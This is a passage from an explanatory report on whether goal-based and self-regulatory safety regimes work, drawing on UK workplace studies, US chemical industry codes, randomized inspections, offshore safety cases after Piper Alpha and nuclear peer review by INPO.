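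Walters and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and could not. The original model had 42 variables for only 432 workplaces, and some categories contained a handful of cases. In the new analysis, the effect of committees chosen entirely by unions was no longer statistically significant. One other type of committee still seemed to reduce injuries, but only 12 workplaces had it. Analyses of a 1998 survey did not support the original finding either. Walters and colleagues concluded only that firms should not leave safety to management alone.

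They also studied ten workplaces, five in chemicals and five in construction, through interviews, questionnaires and company records. In chemicals, the sites with well-developed consultation also managed safety more systematically and had better accident records than the industry average. This doesn't show that consultation prevented accidents, because a well-run company may be good at both consultation and safety. On the construction sites, subcontractors' employees consistently had less say than the main contractor's staff. Consultation worked better at the two sites with a union presence, one of which had a full-time safety representative for the whole site.

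Walters and colleagues used these cases and earlier research to list the preconditions for effective representation. The law has to give strong direction, and outside inspectors have to enforce it. Senior managers have to be committed to safety and consultation, and the firm has to be competent at assessing and controlling its risks. Workers need representatives who are independent of management, keep in touch with the people they represent and have a union's support. Most of the ten workplaces did not meet these preconditions, although the researchers thought they had probably picked some of the better workplaces.

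Coverage was another problem, because by 2005 only about seven million of Britain's 21 million workers belonged to a union. Regulations from 1996 require employers to consult everyone else, but employers can do this directly, without any representatives. Where non-union representatives exist, they have no legal right to inspect the workplace or demand a safety committee. Inspectors rarely, if ever, enforced the consultation rules for union or non-union workers.

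### The Löfstedt review and its critics

By 2010 the political argument had turned to whether Britain had too much safety law. Prime minister David Cameron's new year's resolution for 2012 was "to kill off the health and safety culture for good". His government had asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, to review the legislation. *The Changing Legitimacy of Health and Safety, 1960-2015*, a history based on archives, interviews and focus groups, records that Löfstedt's 2011 report formally supported the existing regime. He was more worried about a stream of press stories that blamed safety law for stopping harmless activities.

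In a 2013 article, Phil James, Steve Tombs and David Whyte questioned whether the review had been independent. Tombs and Whyte had earlier described such attacks on safety law as part of a political rejection of regulation that had been growing since the late 1970s. The history takes a middle position, noting that the reviews backed the regime but also gave its opponents a platform, and that people had argued over the politics of safety law long before 2010.

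The injury record supports Löfstedt's decision to keep the 1974 framework, since nothing in the record suggests that Britain would be safer without the Act. But Dawson and Walters both found that self-regulation depended on outside enforcement. In March 2011, months before Löfstedt reported, the government announced that HSE would cut its proactive inspections by about a third, or 11,000 a year. The fall in the death rate began to slow around 2009/10, so the cut cannot have started the slowdown, though it may have made further progress harder.

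## What do statistical studies of safety plans and industry codes show?

Britain applied the 1974 Act to almost everyone at once, so nobody can compare similar British firms with and without it. Better comparisons are possible in the United States, where some states made factories write pollution plans and others did not, and some chemical companies adopted their industry's code while others stayed outside it. Studies of these cases suggest that planning laws reduce pollution somewhat and that an industry code without sanctions does not. The same industry code may have reduced accidents, though the evidence is shaky. Inspections seem to cut ordinary injuries by about a tenth, but we can learn little about disasters from any of this research.

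Much of the statistical research measures pollution instead of safety because the data are better. Since 1987, most sizeable American factories have had to report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that the federal Environmental Protection Agency runs. The database covers thousands of individual plants over many years, but companies supply the figures themselves, and regulators can rarely check them.

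### Laws that require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based regulations, which required plants using toxic chemicals to review their production processes and plan how to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used Toxics Release Inventory data to compare about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws.

This kind of comparison uses plants in other states to estimate what would have happened in the planning states without the law. In an invented example, if releases fell by 20 per cent at plants in the planning states and by 12 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law would be 8 percentage points. The estimate is wrong if releases would have fallen faster in the planning states anyway, for instance because voters there were also pressing companies in other ways.

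Bennear found that total releases fell more at plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste, which the laws were meant to encourage. This is the best statistical support for management-based regulation, but it concerns routine pollution, which a plant produces every day and can measure.

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found a less encouraging result. Bui followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the effect of state pollution prevention programmes from the different dates at which they started. Releases fell by about 12 per cent on average after a state started a programme. The fall was about 24 per cent in states that acted before 1990 but only 5 per cent in states that acted later. The 5 per cent fall was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been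 due to chance. Bui's explanation is that ideas for cutting waste had already spread from the early states to the late ones.

The two studies overlap only in part. The programmes Bui studied mostly offered technical advice, education and grants, or charged fees and penalties connected with reporting, so her results do not isolate the effect of having to write a plan. She also credits a 1990 federal law with cutting releases by 65 to 76 per cent. This estimate is hard to believe because it is about as large as the total fall in releases over the period, and the law took effect everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected plants for comparison.

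Bui also found that some effects wore off, which matters more for self-regulation. Education programmes in the early states, for example, had a large effect at first, but it then shrank. She suggests that companies may have cut pollution partly to avoid stricter laws, and lost interest when none came. If so, Ayres and Braithwaite were right that an industry needs to believe the government will escalate.

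When states charged plants a fee for filing their reports, reported releases went up. The fee is unlikely to have made plants pollute more. Plants that felt watched probably counted more carefully or preferred to err on the high side. Penalties for failing to report reduced releases only of the chemicals that regulators could most easily monitor. In any study that relies on the Inventory, a law that makes companies count their releases more carefully can appear to increase pollution.

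### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

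The code contained ten principles and over 100 management practices, but no targets. It asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company choose the amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

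King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A company improved if this figure, averaged over its plants, went down from one year to the next.

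Members started out polluting more than comparable non-members, and in a simple regression they also improved more slowly. But companies choose whether to join, and those that join may differ in ways the data don't record. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second test was weak because few companies changed status. Most members had belonged since the start, and membership grew only from 130 companies to 160. The safest reading is that the code did not speed up members' improvement, and King and Lenox are rightly cautious about claiming that it slowed members down.

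The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, companies outside the code began cutting emissions faster, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest as one explanation that the code protected members from scrutiny, and campaigners and neighbours turned their attention to other companies.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with self-selection more thoroughly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that would lead a plant to join the code without directly changing its pollution, so they used the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces a chemical company to clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining the code costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work. Its factory in Louisiana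 then becomes a member too, for reasons unconnected with Louisiana.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase from joining offset roughly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what a company learns in one state doesn't help it in another, which is doubtful for a company with a single engineering department. The size of the estimated effect also depends on the details of the calculation. In an earlier draft that used fewer plants and focused on pollution relative to plant size, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect in most versions of the calculation and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. They also criticised King and Lenox for estimating plant size from a production figure that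 companies reported very inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

So there is real doubt about whether the code made pollution worse. The two teams used different methods, and neither found that the code reduced pollution.

Other voluntary programmes have a mixed record. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) sort the studies into those that find such programmes effective, ineffective or harmful. One difficulty is separating the effect of a voluntary promise from the effect of the law. In one case, the federal government invited over 5,000 companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995, and they did so a year early. But according to Bui, the Clean Air Act, which is binding, also covered almost all of those releases.

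### Responsible Care and accidents

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they matched the chemical plants to federal records of accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. They found 304 such accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year).

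Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the code reduced accidents at member plants by 69 per cent, to 1.32 per 100 plants from the 4.31 they would have had without it. The estimate adjusts for self-selection and for the fact that members tended to run more hazardous plants. Before adjustment, member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

To adjust for self-selection, the study used the share of a company's releases that federal law already required it to control. A company with a high share could join cheaply because it had to cut that pollution anyway. The study argues that the required equipment, which burns or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant, has nothing to do with preventing explosions and falls. This is plausible, but a plant that rebuilds part of its process to fit the equipment may also become safer, and the study would then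 attribute the law's effect to the code.

The 69 per cent estimate has more serious weaknesses. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant at all. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran simply matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants instead of 2.99.

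The study's estimates are also inconsistent. For accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code, the estimated rate without the code is 6.70 per 100 plants. That is higher than the estimate for all accidents, which is impossible because these accidents are part of the total. Fitting each model separately to a few hundred accidents can easily produce this result, and the inconsistency suggests that the true effect could be much smaller than the headline figure.

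### Why might a code prevent accidents but not pollution?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys the company's property, raises its insurance premiums and exposes it to lawsuits. Preventing one often takes more attention from managers, which costs fairly little money, and workers cooperate because they are the ones who would get hurt. The code prompted some of that attention by requiring chief executives to sign the annual report and explain themselves to their peers at regional meetings, and by requiring plants to audit their own safety.

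Cutting toxic releases usually means buying new equipment or redesigning a process. Many of the chemicals in the Inventory were legal to release, so companies gained little from the expense. In the incentive model, s is low and C is high for pollution, while the reverse is true for accidents. A code with no sanctions can draw a company's attention to measures already in its interest, but it gives the company little reason to take any others.

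This account fits the theory well and may be right, but a stronger accident result would make it more convincing, because one barely significant estimate can differ from another study's result by chance.

The industry eventually toughened the code. It responded to the pollution research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to *The Duke Chronicle*'s *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an independent third party, which critics of the original code had wanted.

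*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* tested whether outside certification reduced accidents, using data from 1,460 chemical plants between 1995 and 2010, and found no significant effect. There were so few accidents that the test could have missed a modest improvement. Certifiers may also have been checking for management systems that members already had.

### Inspections and legal pressure

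Government inspection may help where certification alone is not enough. In their 2010 paper *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made it without being explicitly threatened.

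Those two results match what Ayres and Braithwaite expected. A plant that makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away, while regular surveillance keeps a willing plant from gradually neglecting its promise. Plants with a poor record of compliance were less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve. The study's main weakness is that regulators choose which plants to watch, and Short and Toffel could adjust only for the differences between plants that they could measure.

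California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random from lists of firms in dangerous industries, which makes it possible to compare inspected and uninspected workplaces fairly. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that were inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. They found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

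The same three researchers published a larger study in 2023, based on a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 per cent. They calculated that the regulator could have prevented over twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where it would help most.

Random assignment makes these the most trustworthy results in the field. But they measure the effect of an inspector's visit and do not compare goal-based law with prescriptive rules. American inspectors mostly enforce specific standards, and a missing machine guard is easier to spot than a poor risk assessment.

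Safe Work Australia's *The Effectiveness of Work Health and Safety Interventions by Regulators* (2013) describes earlier systematic reviews as often inconsistent, and quotes one from 2000 which concluded that safety regulations generally had little or no effect on outcomes. It suggests, as possible explanations of the evidence, that inspections help small firms and firms inspected for the first time most, and that penalties may work better on medium and large firms. It also suggests that inspections may make injuries less severe without making them much rarer. The Californian result is consistent with this, since costs there fell much more than the number of injuries.

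In this account, small firms mainly need someone to explain what the law requires, while large firms already know but worry about their reputation. An AI company or an oil company would be in the second group, so advice without any prospect of a penalty is likely to achieve less with them.

### Why rare disasters defeat these methods

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents, but their two estimates still differed by a factor of more than four. There are far fewer disasters to study.

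Imagine an industry that has suffered one disaster every ten years on average. The government changes the law and waits 20 years to see whether it has worked. If the law made no difference, one would expect two disasters in that time. But if disasters strike independently and at a constant rate, the number varies by luck:

- chance of no disasters = e^−2 = 13.5 per cent
- chance of exactly one = 2 × e^−2 = 27.1 per cent

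Together these come to about 41 per cent, so an industry that has had half as many disasters, or none, may have done nothing to improve safety.

A record with no disasters is more informative, but it would have to last about 30 years to reject the old rate at the 5 per cent level. At the old rate of 0.1 disasters a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−0.1t), which falls to 0.05 when t is about 30.

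The government would also need the law to work extremely well, because a better industry can still be unlucky. This table gives the chance of a clean record at different true rates:

| True rate of disaster | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years (no improvement) | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 years | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 years | 90% | 82% | 74% |

If the law halved the risk, which would be a great success, the industry would still have only a 22 per cent chance of going 30 years without a disaster. A good law would therefore usually fail a test that required no disasters in that time.

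Researchers can shorten the wait by combining data from several countries or many sites. Ten countries, for example, provide 30 country-years of experience in three years. But this assumes that the countries face the same danger under similar laws, so the results become less reliable the more the countries differ. Changes in technology also make older data less comparable. If an industry replaces its equipment every five years, most of a 30-year record describes machines no longer in use.

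Counting precursor events, such as offshore gas leaks, would also shorten the wait, if they tracked the risk of disaster closely enough.

The National Academies' committee on high-hazard industries reported that claims for and against the different types of regulation were "too often anecdotal", and that systematic evidence on which type works for which problem was lacking. According to the Transportation Research Board, rules that require a safety management system are based on the presumption that steady attention to risk reduces the chance of a catastrophe, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically".

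Waiting for accident figures to prove that regulation is weak can be dangerous. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, many observers thought American offshore regulation was working well. The committee judged that its weaknesses were already apparent in principle but had not yet shown up in the incident data.

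## How well has the approach worked in offshore oil and nuclear power?

Offshore oil and nuclear power are the usual examples of industries that learned to manage extreme hazards largely by themselves. In each, a disaster led to reform, and serious leaks or equipment failures then became much rarer. Nobody can show exactly how much of the decline the reforms caused, but both industries count precursor events, which provide better evidence than a record of disasters alone.

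### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and ignited on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform owned by the American company Occidental. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry and concluded that the gas came from a pump that nobody should have started. Workers had removed its safety valve for checking and covered the gap with a metal disc. According to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, the operators didn't know this because of failures in the handover between shifts and in the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that controls equipment under repair.

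Cullen also blamed senior management. In a 2018 speech reported by Energy Voice, he recalled that managers had rejected undersea shut-off valves and structural fireproofing as impractical. They relied on emergency valves and a water deluge system, and the first explosion wrecked both. They had never systematically listed the platform's hazards, which Cullen called "a dangerously superficial approach".

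The Department of Energy, which was responsible for both oil production and offshore safety, had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Cullen found a striking contrast between the inspectors' findings and the evidence at his inquiry, the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported.

The 1974 Act had applied offshore since 1977, so Occidental already had a general duty to protect its workers. The company still did not study its hazards, and the inspectors did not notice.

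Cullen made 106 recommendations. The most important were that every operator should write a safety case for each installation, and that HSE should replace the Department of Energy as the offshore safety regulator. A minister told Parliament that the government accepted his conclusions (Hansard, 1990). The model for these changes was Norway, which had moved to goal-based regulation after the floating platform *Alexander L. Kielland* capsized in 1980, killing 123 people.

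The British regulations took effect in May 1993. Existing installations had until the end of November 1995 to get a safety case accepted, after which it was illegal to operate without one. A 2005 revision replaced the requirement to resubmit the case every three years with a thorough review at least every five. Another revision in 2015 implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and HSE now regulates the risk of major offshore accidents jointly with an environmental regulator.

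### How a safety case works

The operator of a gas platform with, say, 80 people on board begins by listing everything that could kill many of them at once, such as a gas leak, a well blowout, a collision with a ship or the failure of a platform leg.

It then estimates the risk from each hazard. Suppose a large gas leak is likely once in 20 years, one such leak in 25 would ignite, and one fire in ten would reach the shelter before everyone could leave. The yearly chance of losing the shelter is

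1/20 × 1/25 × 1/10 = 1 in 5,000.

If this hazard would kill half the people on board, the expected number of deaths is 40 × 1/5,000 = 0.008 a year. Better fireproofing might mean that only one fire in 50 reached the shelter in time, which would cut the risk to 1 in 25,000 a year. The operator has to install it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to that reduction in risk.

The safety case turns this analysis into an argument. One claim might be that everyone can shelter for an hour and then escape. The operator would support it with fire tests on the walls, maintenance records for the gas detectors, results from evacuation drills and a count of the lifeboat places. The operator has less freedom over lifeboat places than the term "goal-based" suggests, because HSE's code of practice calls for places for 150 per cent of the people on board, in this case 120, unless the operator can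 justify another standard.

A finished case also describes how the operator manages safety, and usually runs to several hundred pages. The operator must consult the workers' safety representatives about the case but doesn't have to accept their proposals.

HSE's specialists then look for weak points. They might ask why the operator thinks only one leak in 25 would ignite, since the risk would be five times higher if the true figure were one in five. During the first round of cases, HSE put such concerns in "issue notes", and the most serious had to be resolved before it would accept the case. The operator pays for the hours HSE's staff spend on this review.

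If the case is still poor, HSE can refuse to accept it, in which case the installation can't lawfully operate. HSE can also use its ordinary powers to order improvements, stop dangerous work or prosecute. Once HSE has accepted a case, the regulations require the operator to do what it promised in the case.

Inspectors check this by visiting, usually for two or three days and with advance notice. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records 114 inspections at 112 installations that year. Inspectors scored topics such as maintenance and evacuation, and 26 per cent of the scores were poor or worse. HSE identified 752 breaches, issued 28 formal notices and dealt with most of the rest by letter. It inspects operators with bad scores more often and in more depth.

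### The first official evaluation

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) covers the first two years. Companies submitted safety cases for all 216 existing installations on time. By March 1995, HSE had sent 588 issue notes serious enough to threaten acceptance, and companies had resolved 545 of them.

Some of the resulting changes were substantial. Companies replaced six mooring lines on one floating platform and improved the heat protection on a drilling rig's route to its lifeboats. The owner of another rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE had not yet needed to reject any case outright.

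But in a small sample of cases, only about 10 per cent of the issue notes led to a tangible safety improvement. The rest led to a clearer explanation or more information. If the same share held for all 588 notes, HSE's questions produced about 60 improvements. This estimate leaves out anything that companies fixed before submitting their cases because they knew HSE would read them. HSE thought these earlier fixes could matter at least as much.

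HSE also looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Across all 13, predicted deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. These were the companies' own estimates, and much of the work was unfinished. HSE acknowledged that commercial plans and other responses to Piper Alpha had probably contributed.

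Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten more said the main influence was Cullen's report. Of 1,102 workers who filled in a questionnaire, 72 per cent felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. Almost a quarter wrongly believed that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. The regulations had cost the industry about £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

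### Leaks in British waters

Gas or oil has to escape before it can burn, so leaks are the most useful precursor events offshore. HSE classifies leaks as minor, significant or major, and the table combines significant and major leaks. The figures for 2001/02 come from HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, those for 2012 from HSE's 2021 statistics, and the provisional ones for 2024 and 2025 from HSE's quarterly release report of February 2026.

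| Year | Major and significant releases |
|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 |
| 2012 | 47 |
| 2024 | 27 |
| 2025 | 19 |

There were no major releases in 2024 or 2025. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists one in February 2026, a spill of 500 kg of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

The fall in serious releases partly reflects the decline of the industry. British output dropped from over four million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2001 to about 1.6 million in 2012, so serious releases per barrel did not fall. That measure is harsh, however, because leaks come from pipes, valves and joints, and an old platform needs nearly as many of them even when it produces less oil.

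Between 2012 and 2021, the rate of releases per barrel fell by about 30 per cent, not counting releases reportable only under European rules that did not apply in 2012. There were 28 of these among the 91 releases in 2021, and including them makes the rate appear unchanged.

It is much harder to credit safety cases with the improvement. HSE's database of releases starts in 1992, just before the regulations took effect, so there is no good record of how often platforms leaked under the old system. Later changes in the number of releases don't closely track the regulations either. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* describes a joint campaign against leaks that HSE and the industry ran in the early 2000s. Serious releases then rose again for a while, although every platform still had a safety case.

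HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating. Releases rose in 2024, and at a meeting in May 2025 the RMT union reported maintenance backlogs and workers who were afraid to raise concerns, according to HSE (2025).

### Norway's measure of risk

Norway has a better measure of the danger, an annual study of risk that it developed to settle a dispute. In the late 1990s, unions said offshore safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while companies said it had never been better. The regulator brought both sides into a forum and began publishing the study. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) explains how the study works.

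The study counts leaks, loss of control in wells, ships on a collision course and structural damage. It gives each event a weight equal to the number of deaths one would expect from it, given its severity and the type of installation. The overall indicator is

risk = (sum of the weights) ÷ (hours worked).

For example, 20 small leaks weighted 0.01 each would add 0.2 to the indicator, while one dangerous blowout weighted 0.5 would add 0.5. The weighting makes the indicator more meaningful than a simple count, but a single severe event can make it rise sharply.

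Norway had about 100 precursor events a year just after 2000 and just under 40 a year from 2013 onwards. Larger gas and oil leaks fell from about 40 a year to six in 2012. The overall risk indicator fell more steeply than the number of events, then levelled off. Norway's regulator, Havtil, recorded 34 precursor events in 2025, including five leaks.

This is strong evidence that offshore work became safer, but not that goal-based law was the cause, because Norway adopted its regime in the 1980s and the fall came two decades later. Measuring the risk may have helped. Vinnem, who worked on the study for its first ten years, says that both sides quickly accepted its finding that the risk was not low, and that their acceptance started the improvement.

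Vinnem suspects that falling oil prices ended the progress, as companies renegotiated contracts and cut costs. The timing does not fit perfectly, because the number of events had stopped falling before prices collapsed in 2014. But there are other signs of pressure on costs. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on permanent installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and over 40 per cent of workers said that poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

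### The North Sea and the United States

American offshore law consisted mostly of detailed technical rules until after 2010, when the government also began requiring safety management programmes. The Transportation Research Board compared how the two systems operate:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations | Over 2,000 | About 320 |
| Regulator's staff | About 120 inspectors | About 125 in the offshore division |
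| Typical inspection | A few hours, sometimes unannounced | Two or three days, announced |
| Formal notices | About 2,400 (2016) | 35 (2015) |

The Board did not try to judge which system was safer. The number of notices can't show this either, because British inspectors find many breaches but usually work with the operator to fix them. British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions told the Board that goal-based regulation had reduced the risk of disaster, but admitted that this was hard to measure.

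A presidential commission reported in 2011 that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. Many of the same companies worked in both regions, so company policy probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the regions differ in their platforms, contractors and workforce as well as their laws, and most offshore deaths come from ordinary accidents rather than disasters.

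The Board's more useful finding is that goal-based regulation needs regulators who can challenge a company's analysis. British and Norwegian regulators employ engineers who can do this, while many American inspectors had trained to work through a checklist. When the United States began requiring safety management programmes, companies tended to adopt standard ones instead of writing their own, and seemed more interested in having the documents than in using them. The regulator first let companies audit themselves, found that this didn't work and switched to outside auditors.

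### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that confirmation bias is a basic flaw in safety cases, because a person whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, and start early enough to change the design. A British inquiry had recently criticised the safety case for the Nimrod military aircraft on similar grounds.

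Leveson also complained that supporters had hardly any evidence beyond opinion and experience that safety cases work. The offshore record largely supports her. HSE's first evaluation relied on surveys and companies' predictions, and the later fall in leaks has too many possible causes to attribute it to safety cases.

Defenders accept the danger of confirmation bias but think a well-run process can control it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call on those writing a safety argument to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. A written argument also gives outside critics specific claims to challenge. Defenders can add that the evidence for prescriptive rules is no better for rare disasters.

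The early British cases support both sides. HSE found fundamental flaws in the risk calculations for one drilling rig, and the owner had to redo much of the analysis. The owner had been satisfied with its own argument, as Leveson would predict. But HSE was independent and could reject the safety case, a protection that is missing when nobody outside the company has that power.

Outsiders can't easily judge how good the British arguments are, because accepted offshore safety cases are not public.

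### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry took a different approach, in which companies inspect one another. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, but staff there noticed in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos urging clearer instructions for operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

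The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. One of its first jobs was to collect reports of equipment failures and mistakes, work out which ones mattered and tell every plant what to do about them.

INPO also inspects plants roughly every two years. A team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks watching people work. It looks for excellence, not just compliance with federal rules, and gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

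The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the system from the inside, describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO gathered the industry's chief executives once a year and showed them every company's grade, by name, so that executives with poor grades were exposed in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

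Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the president and chief executive soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant if persuasion failed.

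### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American reactors became more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, plants' output rose from about 56 per cent of the maximum possible to 88 per cent.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Because the country has had around 100 reactors for most of that time, this amounts to more than 4,000 reactor-years, which is enough to be informative. American plants had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. If the true rate had stayed at one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in the next 4,000 would be

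e^(−4,000/500) = e^−8 = 0.03 per cent.

The earlier rate is based on a single accident, so it could be far off. But even at one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a clean record would be only about 2 per cent. The risk has therefore very probably fallen.

INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island and keeps its own inspectors at every plant. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. Owners also had growing commercial reasons to avoid breakdowns. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied plants that states had let regulated utilities transfer to companies selling power in a competitive market. She found no sign that their safety got worse, and some measures improved.

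The system has also missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught that leaking acid was eating through the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse. By the time workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the cooling water.

### Why did nuclear operators police one another?

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that every nuclear operator had a stake in the safety of the worst-run plant, because another accident might have closed the whole industry. Three Mile Island had already hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, as the government delayed new licences and ordered expensive changes, and the public was frightened.

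For example, suppose there are 50 operators, and an accident at one would cost each of the others $1 billion. A precaution at the weakest plant would cut the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 10,000. Its value to the other operators is

49 × 1/10,000 × $1 billion = $4.9 million a year.

Each of the other operators gains only $100,000, too little to pay for inspecting someone else's plant. If they share the cost through a body like INPO, inspection is well worth the money. In the incentive model, their losses raise the share of the harm that falls on the industry, but they don't include an accident's harm to the public.

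Bhopal also damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, yet the industry's code had no inspectors or penalties in its first years. The nuclear companies had two advantages. Most were local monopolies in the 1980s and didn't compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes and usually recover safety costs through electricity bills. They also had a federal regulator that could shut any of them down.

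The arrangement depends on secrecy, because companies are franker when their critics can't read the reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group. The public therefore has to trust that INPO is as tough as its members say.

### Which of the six conditions did they meet?

Both industries met five of the six conditions fairly well. Their companies were large and employed skilled engineers, and an accident could destroy an expensive platform or reactor. Their technology changed slowly enough for engineers to agree on good practice. Most American reactors running in 2000 used designs from the 1960s and 1970s. HSE and the NRC had experts, access and the power to stop operations. Both industries also recorded precursor events and acted on them, although each began doing so systematically only after a disaster.

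Independent voices had less influence. Offshore workers in Britain and Norway have safety representatives with legal rights, and Norwegian unions helped create the country's measure of offshore risk. But a British operator can reject the representatives' advice, and some workers still fear speaking up. INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety body, is independent of any one plant's managers but not of the industry. The NRC, the federal regulator, did most to represent people outside the industry.

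## How have goal-based regimes failed?

Offshore operators and nuclear companies answered to expert regulators who could shut them down. Goal-based regimes without that check have done much worse. A British military aircraft, a New Zealand coal mine, tens of thousands of New Zealand homes and a London tower block all failed under rules that set a goal and left the method to someone else. In each case, nobody with the power to act on the warnings did so in time.

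### The Nimrod's safety case

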